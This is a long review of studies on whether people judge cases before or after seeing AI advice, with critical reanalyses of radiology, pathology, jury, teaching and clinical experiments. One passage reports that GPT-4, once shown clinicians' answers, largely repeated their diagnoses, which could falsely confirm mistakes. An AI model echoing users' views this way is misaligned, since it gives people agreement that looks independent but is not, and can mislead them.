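Researchers can test whether people weigh an AI's answer fairly by giving everyone the same cases and AI output and varying only when they see that output. In AI-first order, people see the AI's answer before they record a judgement. In human-first order, they record a judgement first and can change it after seeing the AI's answer.

If the two orders lead to different final answers, something other than the evidence has influenced people, but we can't tell from the difference alone which group went wrong. Suppose the teacher and the marking program are equally reliable, so that a fair compromise between her 40 and its 60 would be 50. She might finish at 55 if she sees the 60 first, which is too close to the program's mark, and at 44 if she writes down her 40 first, which is too close to her own. Judging first may therefore weaken the pull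 of the AI's answer but anchor people to their own.

The order can also change how much work people do. A teacher who must write down a mark before seeing the AI's has to read the essay, whereas one who has already seen the AI's mark may skim it. If people answer better when they judge first, that could be because they read more closely rather than because they weigh the evidence more fairly.

### Experts reading the same X-rays

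Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The researchers favoured X-rays on which other experts had disagreed, because these left more room for the AI to influence people. They counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously read the image had marked it.

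The AI gave a confidence score for every finding, and a red triangle marked those that scored 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight saw it only after giving their own answers for each image.

| Measure | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that readers marked as present | 71% | 65% |
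| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The "clearer findings" are those the researchers expected radiologists to agree on, so their reference answers are the most reliable. Each finding is either present or absent, so when the AI is wrong, a reader who is also wrong has given the same answer. AI-first readers therefore agreed with 96 percent of the AI's right answers and 38 percent of its wrong ones, while human-first readers agreed with 94 and 34 percent. Judging first made readers less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

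If these estimates are correct, seeing the AI's answer first raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. It would therefore improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was wrong on fewer than a third of the findings. But the differences are small and come from only 19 people. The overall accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because only 7 percent of the findings were present. A reader who marked nothing would have scored 93 percent, higher than either group and just below the AI's 94 percent.

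The red triangles provide better evidence of anchoring. A finding that scores 59 percent is almost as likely to be present as one that scores 60, and readers could see the scores. Yet AI-first readers marked 20 percent of the findings that scored just below the threshold (55 to 59 percent) and 48 percent of those just above it (60 to 65 percent). Human-first readers marked 25 and 40 percent. The triangle itself seems to have influenced readers, especially those who saw it first.

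This result partly answers Collins's objection to the experiments on predicting grades. Trust in the AI might justify following its scores, but it can't easily justify such a large jump between two similar scores. Readers who were unsure how to interpret the scores might sensibly have used the triangle as a guide, but that would not explain why the jump was larger when readers saw the AI's output first.

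Seeing the AI's answer first influenced readers less when the finding was critical. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need urgent care, AI-first readers marked it 76 percent of the time and human-first readers 65 percent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that readers put more effort into the critical findings, but they decided on this comparison after seeing the main results.

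Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so a study of this size could have missed a substantial delay.

### When people keep their first answer

The human-first readers revised 70 of the 10,560 judgements they made before seeing the AI's output. Even when their first answer conflicted with the AI's, they changed it only about 5 percent of the time.

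The human-first readers would probably have been more accurate if they had deferred to the AI more often. Their final answers differed from the AI's on about 11 percent of findings, and the AI was about four percentage points more accurate overall. Since a finding is either present or absent, one side must be right in each disagreement, so the AI must have been right and the reader wrong on about 7.5 percent of findings, and the reverse on about 3.5 percent. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements, at least according to the majority of the earlier radiologists.

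Answering before seeing the AI's answer reduced anchoring on the AI, but readers then held on to their own answers, including many that the AI could have corrected. They may have done so partly because they wrongly believed they were more accurate than the AI. Fogliato and colleagues also point to the effort of reopening a finished analysis and to research in which people found it hard to reverse their decisions.

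### When people give up their first answer

People do not always keep their first judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. In each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards the same verdict. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

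Human-first participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. AI-first participants confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave their own after the AI's had disappeared from the screen.

In the case with the wrong AI rating, 66 percent of human-first participants were right before they saw it, while only 37 percent of AI-first participants were right when they gave their own rating after seeing it. The human-first group lost most of this advantage once they saw the AI's rating, with just 43 percent giving the right final answer. The six-point gap between the groups' final answers could easily be due to chance.

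Of the 74 human-first participants, only 10 finished with the AI's wrong answer. Another 32 finished with the right one, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", which counted as wrong. They had compromised between the right answer and the AI's, perhaps because the AI had been right in both earlier cases. But the witness statements were meant to make the verdict fairly clear.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, made the statements even clearer and used a scale from 0 to 100 for participants' own ratings. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the statements in these cases pointed to innocence, human-first participants gave an average rating of 18 before seeing the AI's rating, and AI-first participants gave 28 after seeing it. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The AI's wrong rating shifted participants' ratings by about ten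 points even though it was no longer on the screen. But when participants confirmed or modified the AI's rating, the order again made little difference. About 31 percent of the human-first group and 30 percent of the AI-first group got all three cases right.

The way people entered their final answers may explain why Agudo's participants gave up their first judgement while the radiologists kept theirs. A radiologist's answers stayed in place unless she changed them, but Agudo's participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating. They therefore started from the AI's answer even if they had already given their own. A human-first procedure may protect people less if it ends by asking them to approve the AI's answer.

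### Trainee teachers with good and bad advice

The largest lasting benefit from judging first appeared in a trial with trainee teachers. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainees at a Chinese university to judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

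GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and the researcher then edited them so that half were misleading. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation described the silence as a sign of low engagement and emphasised calling on students at random.

When the recommendation was misleading, the human-first group answered correctly 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for the AI-first group. Human-first trainees copied both parts of the misleading recommendation 25.8 percent of the time, and AI-first trainees did so 46.8 percent of the time. After adjustment for trainees' earlier scores and scenario difficulty, the AI-first group did worse with misleading advice than trainees without AI. The human-first group did about as well as those without AI.

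Human-first trainees also revised their first answers. When the recommendation was right, they changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 19.5 percent of all cases, correcting more than a third of the answers they had first got wrong. They finished with 65.2 percent correct, compared with 66.2 percent for the AI-first group.

Yan describes the difference with good advice as not statistically detectable, but the confidence interval includes effects of judging first that range from lowering accuracy by about 12 points to raising it by about 3. If judging first lowers accuracy with good advice by one point, it still improves accuracy overall whenever the AI is wrong more than about 6 percent of the time. If it lowers accuracy by 12 points, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43 percent of the time for judging first to help overall. The trial therefore supports judging first when advice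 is often misleading, but it doesn't show whether judging first helps when the AI is accurate.

The two groups also followed slightly different procedures. AI-first trainees answered, received a prompt to reread the scenario, and answered again, while human-first trainees went straight from the recommendation to their final answer. The human-first group had therefore seen the recommendation more recently, which should have made it harder to resist. Because the trial varied closer reading, having an answer to compare with the AI's, and commitment to that answer all together, the benefit of answering first could still have come from any of them.

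### An AI that anchors on the clinician

In the experiments so far, the AI's output did not depend on the person's answer. A chatbot can respond to that answer, which creates a new problem when the person answers first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

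The researchers gave GPT-4 special instructions for working with clinicians. In the AI-first group, clinicians could read GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. In the human-first group, they first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

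The AI also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions, a table listing each candidate diagnosis, its source (the clinician, the AI or both), and the main evidence for and against it. Human-first clinicians saw the table straight after the AI's analysis, while it was optional for AI-first clinicians. Both groups could then question the AI about the case.

Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 percent on average. Those who judged the case first averaged 75 percent using ordinary resources alone, then 82 percent after seeing the AI's answer. These scores are percentages of the points on a 19-point marking scheme that rewarded reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so they are not rates of correct diagnosis. Some of the second group's improvement might have come from taking a second look at the case rather than from the AI.

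Scores did not differ reliably between clinicians who saw the AI's answer first and those who judged the case first. The AI-first group scored an estimated 3.0 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons and needs confirmation. AI-first clinicians averaged 631 seconds per case and human-first clinicians 688, a difference that could also be due to chance.

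Human-first clinicians revised their answers much more readily than Fogliato's radiologists. The clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. All 14 clinicians who entered only the required information into the AI, without chatting further, still changed something in their answers.

But the AI's opinion was not fully independent of the clinicians'. The instructions told it to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but those answers were in the same message. To check whether it had done so, Everett and colleagues compared 58 sets of AI output, half from each order, with the initial answers of clinicians who had answered first. When the AI had received a clinician's answers, its list included all three of that clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it had not.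 For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

The sample covered only two of the written cases, but the gap for diagnoses is too large to dismiss. A human-first clinician who saw her diagnoses on the AI's list might have taken this as independent support when the AI had partly repeated her own ideas. If one of those ideas was wrong, the list could have falsely confirmed it. A system could keep the two opinions independent by analysing the case without the clinician's answers and hiding the result until she has recorded them.

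### Why the results differ

Earlier experiments with lay people also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which judging first slightly improved predictions, another in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and a third in which it had no detectable effect. The AI's accuracy explains part of the variation. In the X-ray study and Everett's trial, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, and seeing its answer first worked at least as well as judging first. Agudo made the AI wrong in a third of cases and Yan in half, which gave people far more errors to avoid.

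Early help is more valuable than late help when the AI has information that people lack. In *It Depends on the Timing*, a chatbot gave teams critical information for a product decision during either the first or the second half of their discussion. The teams that received it early made better decisions. People who judge before receiving essential facts form their view independently, but they may have little to base it on.

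People also need to know how accurate the AI is. If they do, it may matter less whether they judge before or after seeing its answer. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment that varies this order and warnings about accuracy separately, but it does not yet report results.

The user's skill also matters, though it is hard to separate from the task's difficulty. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both orders with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports that *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

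The lay people decided whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that classified ten of them correctly. The physicians had the harder task of naming skin diseases from photographs, and their AI was correct about 79 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw highlighted areas, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. Participants in the AI-first group answered while they could see the AI's output, then reconsidered their answers with it hidden.

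Written explanations increased the AI's influence on lay people, whether the AI was right or wrong. Answers with explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, while plain answers raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's conclusion that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner."

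The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy in either group. Xu and colleagues emphasise a rise in "deferential" participants, who got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was about 8 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share was 19 points higher.

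The evidence for that claim is weak. The study divided the physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points represents only three or four people. The label "deferential" is also misleading for this task. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. Each physician saw two or three wrong AI answers, so if those cases were as hard as the rest, about three-quarters of physicians would count as "deferential" even if they ignored the AI. Because their accuracy was already so low, wrong advice could hardly reduce it, so their apparent resistance to that advice is not strong evidence of skill.

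The comparison within the lay group is more informative. Among lay people who judged first, the deferential ones were right 65.8 percent of the time before seeing the AI's output, and the others 72.5 percent. Judging first gives a skilled person a reliable answer to compare with the AI's. A less skilled person's first answer is a weaker standard, and if she sticks with it, she may reject more good advice.

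What happens after the first judgement may matter as much as the order. In human-first order, the radiologists had to compare up to 33 answers per image with the AI's, and they often spent little time on its output. Everett's clinicians received a table showing the disagreements and the evidence on each side, and they revised their answers far more. The radiologists seem to have taken disagreement more seriously in AI-first order. When they identified a finding the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent in human-first order.

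Nobody has yet isolated the effect of displaying disagreements. Everett's trial had no group that received the AI's analysis without access to a synthesis, and its clinicians had a different task, AI and instructions from the radiologists. The AI also failed to produce the synthesis in about a tenth of human-first cases. Even a complete synthesis has fewer disagreements to show if the AI has already adopted the clinician's diagnoses.

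## Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Everett's AI sometimes repeated a clinician's diagnosis because it had read her answers. An AI that hasn't seen a person's answer can also seem to confirm it by making the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues looked for this false confirmation, and for anchoring, in one set of estimates by 28 pathology experts. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analysed confirmation bias, and their 2026 paper analysed anchoring and automation bias.

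### Twenty images, read twice

The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely before genetic tests, which work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25 percent tumour cells. If a sample has too few and the pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

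Of the 28 participants, 25 were fully trained pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated tumour cells in 20 images alone and, two weeks later, in the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that the researchers had trained on one of their three image collections. It was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. Participants could also display coloured dots marking the cells the AI had identified. After each estimate, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

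For half of the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended.

### More accurate, with some new errors

Participants working alone missed the reference value by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. The improvement was statistically significant, but nobody read the images a second time without the AI, so practice could explain some of it.

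Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations by checking whether each estimate was on the correct side of the 25 percent threshold. Participants switched to the AI's side in 67 of the 560 estimates they made with it. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and created one 38 times, so the negative consultation rate was 7 percent of the 560 estimates. This is within the 6 to 11 percent range that Goddard found in other medical fields.

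These switches did slightly more harm than good, though the difference, 38 to 29, could easily be due to chance. Average accuracy can improve without any benefit at the threshold. If the true value is 45 percent, a pathologist who moves from 60 to 50 reduces her error by ten percentage points, but she was already on the correct side of the threshold.

Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, with 19 in each condition. The final estimates in these cases were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and such widely varying errors, the difference could also be due to chance.

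### How much weight the AI's estimate received

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate the weights of the first estimate and the AI's.

| Estimates included | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
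| First estimate closer to the truth than the AI | 0.64 | 0.30 |

A weight of 0.44 means that if the AI's figure had been 20 points higher, the predicted final estimate would be about 9 points higher. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect. But the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234, so it deserved roughly half of the weight. These results do not clearly show that participants gave the AI's figure too much weight.

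More experienced participants seemed to rely on the AI less. The version of the weight of advice that stays between 0 and 1 averaged 0.51 and fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. The estimate for people with more than 15 years' experience was therefore 0.18 lower than for those with less than five, though only two participants had less than five. Rosbach and colleagues point out that relying less on the AI may also lead experienced pathologists to ignore good advice.

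Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI, a borderline significant result, while each extra point of confidence in the estimate made with the AI was associated with 0.08 more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by an AI may follow it more closely. But participants rated their confidence after answering, so those whose estimates ended up close to the AI's may have felt more confident because the two figures agreed.

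### Ten seconds per image

The pathologists' countdown seemed to have an effect, unlike the time limits in the river estimates and the chatbot puzzles. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues explain that time pressure uses up mental resources, so people rely on the AI to save effort.

Relying more on the AI under the countdown may also have been the right response. The most accurate way to average two independent, unbiased estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. If the AI was exactly as accurate as a pathologist without a countdown, its best weight was 0.50 when there was no countdown. The countdown raised the pathologists' average error from 13.55 to 15.29 points, which corresponds to an increase in variance of about 27 percent. The AI's best weight would then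 be 1.27 / (1 + 1.27), or 0.56, an increase of 0.06. In the regression, its weight rose by 0.07.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The countdown added 1.7 points to the average error when participants worked alone but only 0.5 points when they had the AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. The countdown, which blurred the image after a few seconds, was also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually feel rushed because of the number of specimens waiting.

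### When the AI makes the same mistake

For the confirmation analysis, Rosbach and colleagues selected 216 cases in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five points and the participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. For each extra point between a participant's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. Participants therefore ended closer to a wrong AI estimate when their own wrong first estimate had been close to it.

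That result does not require any bias. If a person always gives the AI the same weight w, then

final estimate − AI's estimate = (1 − w) × (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Suppose the AI's figure is 40 and w is 0.4. A pathologist who first said 30 will finish at 34, six points from the AI, while one who first said 20 will finish at 28, twelve points away. The second pathologist ends further from the AI only because she started further away, and the slope is 0.6 for both. The slope would be 0 for someone who always copied the AI and 1 for someone who ignored it, so this measure of confirmation is highest for a person the AI does not influence at all.

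Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce their result, so they added a second analysis. They took the cases in which the first and final estimates were both wrong and split them by whether the AI's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate. When it was, the AI's weight was 0.60 and the first estimate's was 0.25. When it was further away, the AI's weight was 0.43 and the first estimate's was 0.47. The researchers conclude that the pathologists gave an AI more weight when it matched their own mistake, which would be confirmation bias.

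The difference between 0.60 and 0.43 is too uncertain to support that conclusion. The standard errors of the two weights are 0.17 and 0.06, so the gap of 0.17 is about as large as its standard error. The first weight is imprecise partly because there were only 78 close cases, and partly because a regression can't easily separate the influence of two nearly equal numbers.

The selection of cases could also have created the gap, because the analysis includes only wrong final estimates. Suppose a pathologist first says 20, the AI says 45 and the truth is 45. If she adopts the AI's figure, her final estimate is right and the case is excluded. If she barely changes her estimate, the case is included. But if the AI had said 25, the case would be included even if she adopted that figure. The analysis therefore excludes some of the cases in which pathologists most closely followed advice far from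 their first estimate, but keeps those in which they followed wrong advice close to it.

Even a real difference could have other explanations. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) describes a model in which people move further when advice is further away, but by a shrinking share of the distance. If someone moves 6 points towards advice 10 points away and 10 points towards advice 25 points away, the weight falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though they moved further the second time. A pathologist who knows that an AI sometimes miscounts badly also has good reason to discount a figure far from her own.

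In Pálfi's own experiment, general practitioners estimated patients' risk of bowel cancer before and after seeing the result of a validated risk calculator. They gave their own judgement and the calculator about equal weight, and the calculator's influence did not fall substantially when the two conflicted. Rosbach and colleagues cite this study's average weight of 0.54 as evidence of anchoring. The study gives little support to the idea that doctors rely on a system mainly when it agrees with them.

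The pathologists were also more confident when the AI's figure was close to their wrong estimate, with ratings averaging 3.87 compared with 3.24 when it was further away. This is worrying for patients because a confident pathologist is less likely to ask for a second opinion. Agreement between two sources is normally a good reason for confidence, but it was misleading here because the researchers had selected cases in which the answer was wrong. The two groups also contained different images, so the pathologists may have been more confident about some of them before they saw the AI's figure. Comparing each rating with the same person's first-round rating would have shown how much the AI changed it.

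### Why time pressure seemed to have opposite effects

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the slope in their first analysis fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, while anchoring increased. One explanation they offer is that people with more time may return to familiar ways of thinking and reflect on whether they agree with the AI. The other is that people in a hurry may accept the AI's figure whether or not it fits their own view, so that automation bias hides confirmation bias.

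The second explanation is plausible because an AI can confirm a view only if the person has formed one, which may not happen in ten seconds. But the fall in the slope is not separate evidence for it. If the slope equals 1 − w, where w is the AI's weight, a fall from 0.65 to 0.56 means that w rose from 0.35 to 0.44. In the anchoring analysis, it rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The reported weakening of confirmation bias may therefore be the increase in anchoring measured a second time, with the sign reversed.

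Rosbach and colleagues could have separated the two effects by repeating their comparison of close and distant advice with and without the countdown, but they did not. The difference of 0.09 between the two slopes is also only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. There is no good evidence yet that time pressure strengthens or weakens experts' confirmation bias.

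### Physicians assessing ear infections

Rosbach and colleagues took their definition of false confirmation from an experiment in Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Eleven physicians from three Swedish hospitals judged which of ten infants would have repeated ear infections. They first ranked seven risk factors, such as earlier infections and daycare attendance, and made a judgement for each infant. Next they saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. Finally they saw how much weight the AI gave each risk factor, and could change their answer again. Rosenbacke had told the physicians to assume that the AI was validated and met national guidelines, but it was wrong about four of the infants.

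Overall, the physicians were right 50 percent of the time alone, 53 percent after seeing the prediction and 57 percent after seeing the explanation. Over these three steps, their accuracy rose from 53 to 79 percent when the AI was right and fell from 45 to 25 percent when it was wrong. The task was difficult. Seven of the ten infants had repeated infections, so a physician who predicted them for every child would have been right more often than either the physicians or the AI.

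In 24 cases, a physician and the AI had made the same mistake. No physician changed any of these answers after seeing the AI's prediction, and only one did after seeing the explanations. One physician told Rosenbacke, "I don't change where I'm already correct," treating the AI's agreement as proof.

Rosenbacke reports that false confirmation made up about two-thirds of all errors. The closest figure in the results is 29 of the 47 wrong final answers, or 62 percent. But in six of those 29 cases, the physician was right at first and switched to the wrong answer after seeing the AI's prediction, before the AI's explanation confirmed the mistake. The physician and the AI shared the mistake from the start in the other 23 cases, about half of the 47.

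This share also does not mean that the AI caused half of the errors, because the physicians had already made these mistakes and the AI failed to correct them. If physicians are wrong half of the time and an AI is wrong 40 percent of the time, both will be wrong in about 20 percent of cases even if their errors are unrelated. That would be 22 shared mistakes in 110 judgements, and the experiment had 24.

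Larger numbers come from an experiment in which 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas. Rosenbacke and two colleagues reanalysed its results, and Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) responded in *Reply to* with a full count of how often clinicians changed their diagnoses. The AI in this experiment was right about 80 percent of the time and explained its answers. The clinicians made their diagnoses with and without the AI at least two weeks apart, while Rosenbacke's physicians reconsidered theirs in the same session.

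| First answers | Ear infections: physician changed | Skin lesions: clinician changed |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0 of 24 | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Both right | 0 of 35 | 58 of 853 (7%) |
| Only the AI right | 9 of 31 (29%) | 199 of 359 (55%) |
| Only the person right | 6 of 20 (30%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |

The ear infection figures are for the step at which physicians saw the prediction without an explanation. In both experiments, people rarely changed an answer that matched the AI's. But shared mistakes made up only 131 of the 413 errors in the skin study, or 32 percent, so Rosenbacke's two-thirds is not a general figure. The proportion depends on how often the people and the AI are wrong, and how often they are wrong about the same cases.

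Keeping an answer after an AI agrees with it is not necessarily a bias either. A physician who believes the AI is usually right should become more confident when it agrees with her, and she cannot know when both are wrong. She would show confirmation bias if she examined the case less carefully, or trusted the AI more, because she liked its answer. The eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* found that dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with an AI. This suggests that they check less when they agree, although focusing on disagreements can be a sensible use of limited time.

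The danger is greatest when a clinic treats agreement between the physician and the AI as final. *AI and XAI second opinion*, by Rosenbacke and three colleagues, discusses two proposals in medical ethics. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion unless its conclusion differs significantly from the physician's. Jongsma and Sand would ask a second human whether the AI agrees or not. In the ear infection experiment, 24 of the 59 answers on which the AI agreed with the physician were wrong (41 percent), and the first proposal would have accepted all of them. In the skin study, 150 of 1,003 such answers were wrong (15 percent). The safety of relying on agreement therefore depends on how accurate the physician and the AI are, which a clinic would have to measure for its own cases.

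### What would change without the AI

The skin study also shows that answers vary between readings. In 58 cases, the clinician and the AI had both been right, yet the clinician gave a wrong diagnosis the next time. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused these changes. But some of the clinicians may have seen the lesion differently after two weeks or more, as the pathologists may have done with their images.

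This variation can look like anchoring. Suppose 40 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and a pathologist first estimates 25 percent. Two weeks later she looks again, ignores the AI's figure of 45 percent, and estimates 37 percent. She has moved 12 of the 20 points towards the AI's figure, which gives a weight of advice of 0.6, even though her second estimate was just more accurate.

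The regression does not remove the problem. If the true percentages had a standard deviation of 25 points, and every reading and every AI estimate had its own random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, pathologists who never saw the AI's figures would still appear to give them a weight of about 0.42. This is because the AI's figure and the second reading both follow the true percentage, which the first reading measures imperfectly. Real pathologists probably repeat some of their errors, since someone who overestimates the percentage in an image once is likely to do so again. The apparent weight would fall to about 0.21 if half of their error variance carried over from one reading to the next, and to 0 if all of it did.

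Other experiments leave little doubt that a displayed number influences people, so the pathologists' weight of 0.44 is unlikely to be entirely an illusion. But nobody can say how much of it is real without knowing how consistent the pathologists were. The same problem affects several of the other findings:

- The pathologists seemed to give the AI far more weight when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate. A second unaided reading would also tend to move towards the truth, and therefore towards the AI, in those cases.
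- Reliance seemed to rise with the countdown. Hurried first estimates were less accurate, which by itself raises the apparent weight of the AI's figure.
- Experienced pathologists seemed to rely on the AI less, but they may only have been more consistent from one reading to the next.

The two-week gap also complicates the confirmation analysis. Participants saw the AI's figure while viewing the image for the second time, and many had probably forgotten their first estimate. An AI figure that matched that estimate could confirm their opinion only if they had formed the same opinion again.

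The simplest improvement would be a control group that reads the images twice without an AI. Researchers could run the same regression on this group, using the AI figures that its members never saw. Any weight on those figures would come from ordinary variation between readings, so only the extra weight in the AI group would count as influence.

Random assignment would help as well. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon, then received advice from either an algorithm or another clinician. They gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.44 and the other clinician's 0.31. Variation between first and final estimates could affect both weights, but it can't easily explain the difference between them because the trial assigned the source of advice at random.

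To test false confirmation in the same way, researchers could ask pathologists for a fresh estimate of each image, then randomly show them a figure close to it, a figure far from it, or no figure. The analysis would have to include every case, even those in which the pathologist ended up with the right answer. Among pathologists whose fresh estimate was wrong, those who saw a close, equally wrong figure might keep their answer more often, or with more confidence, than those who saw no figure. Any such difference would be the effect of false confirmation. To tell whether that effect was also a bias, the researchers would need to know how accurate the pathologists believed the AI to be.

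## Psychologists and officials who favour advice that fits their view

Mental-health services have begun to consider AI for triage, deciding how urgently patients need care and where to send them. The AI could correct a clinician's mistakes only if she took it seriously when it disagreed with her. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) asked mental-health professionals and psychology students to diagnose a patient from a written case. The participants then saw a mock AI's recommendation, which either matched or contradicted their diagnosis. The study had 114 participants, according to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies by Romeo and Conti (2025).

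Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their diagnosis. Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners show confirmation bias rather than always deferring to AI. Romeo and Conti report a similar conclusion from an experiment by Selten and colleagues, in which 124 police officers assessed burglaries, cash machine robberies and stabbings with recommendations that did or did not fit their judgement.

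The acceptance result is weak evidence of bias. A psychologist who ignored the AI would still "accept" every recommendation that matched her diagnosis and reject every one that didn't. The trust ratings are more informative, but people can have good reasons to trust advice more when it agrees with them.

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* uses the term "rejection bias" for dismissing an AI's recommendation without due consideration because it contradicts one's intuition. Both this error and the opposite one, accepting agreeable advice too readily, depend on how carefully a clinician considers the advice, which a trust rating doesn't measure. Ratings can also differ from behaviour. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited by Romeo and Conti, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from an AI, but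 relied on it anyway.

### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Suppose the teacher gets 70 percent of her pass-or-fail decisions right, and her school installs a new marking program. She thinks the program is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or bad (right 50 percent of the time, like a coin toss). Assume for now that her errors and the program's are independent.

She and a good program will both be right about 63 percent of essays (0.7 × 0.9) and both wrong about 3 percent (0.3 × 0.1), so they will agree on 66 percent. She and a bad program will agree on 50 percent. After one essay, Bayes' theorem gives these chances that the program is good:

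after agreement: 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.50) = 0.57

after disagreement: 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.50) = 0.40

The teacher therefore has a sound reason to prefer a program that agrees with her, even if she has no wish to be proved right. But one essay should change her opinion of the program only slightly. She should expect it to be right about 73 percent of the time after they agree and 66 percent after they disagree. If she and the program agreed on ten essays in a row, the chance that the program is good would rise to 94 percent.

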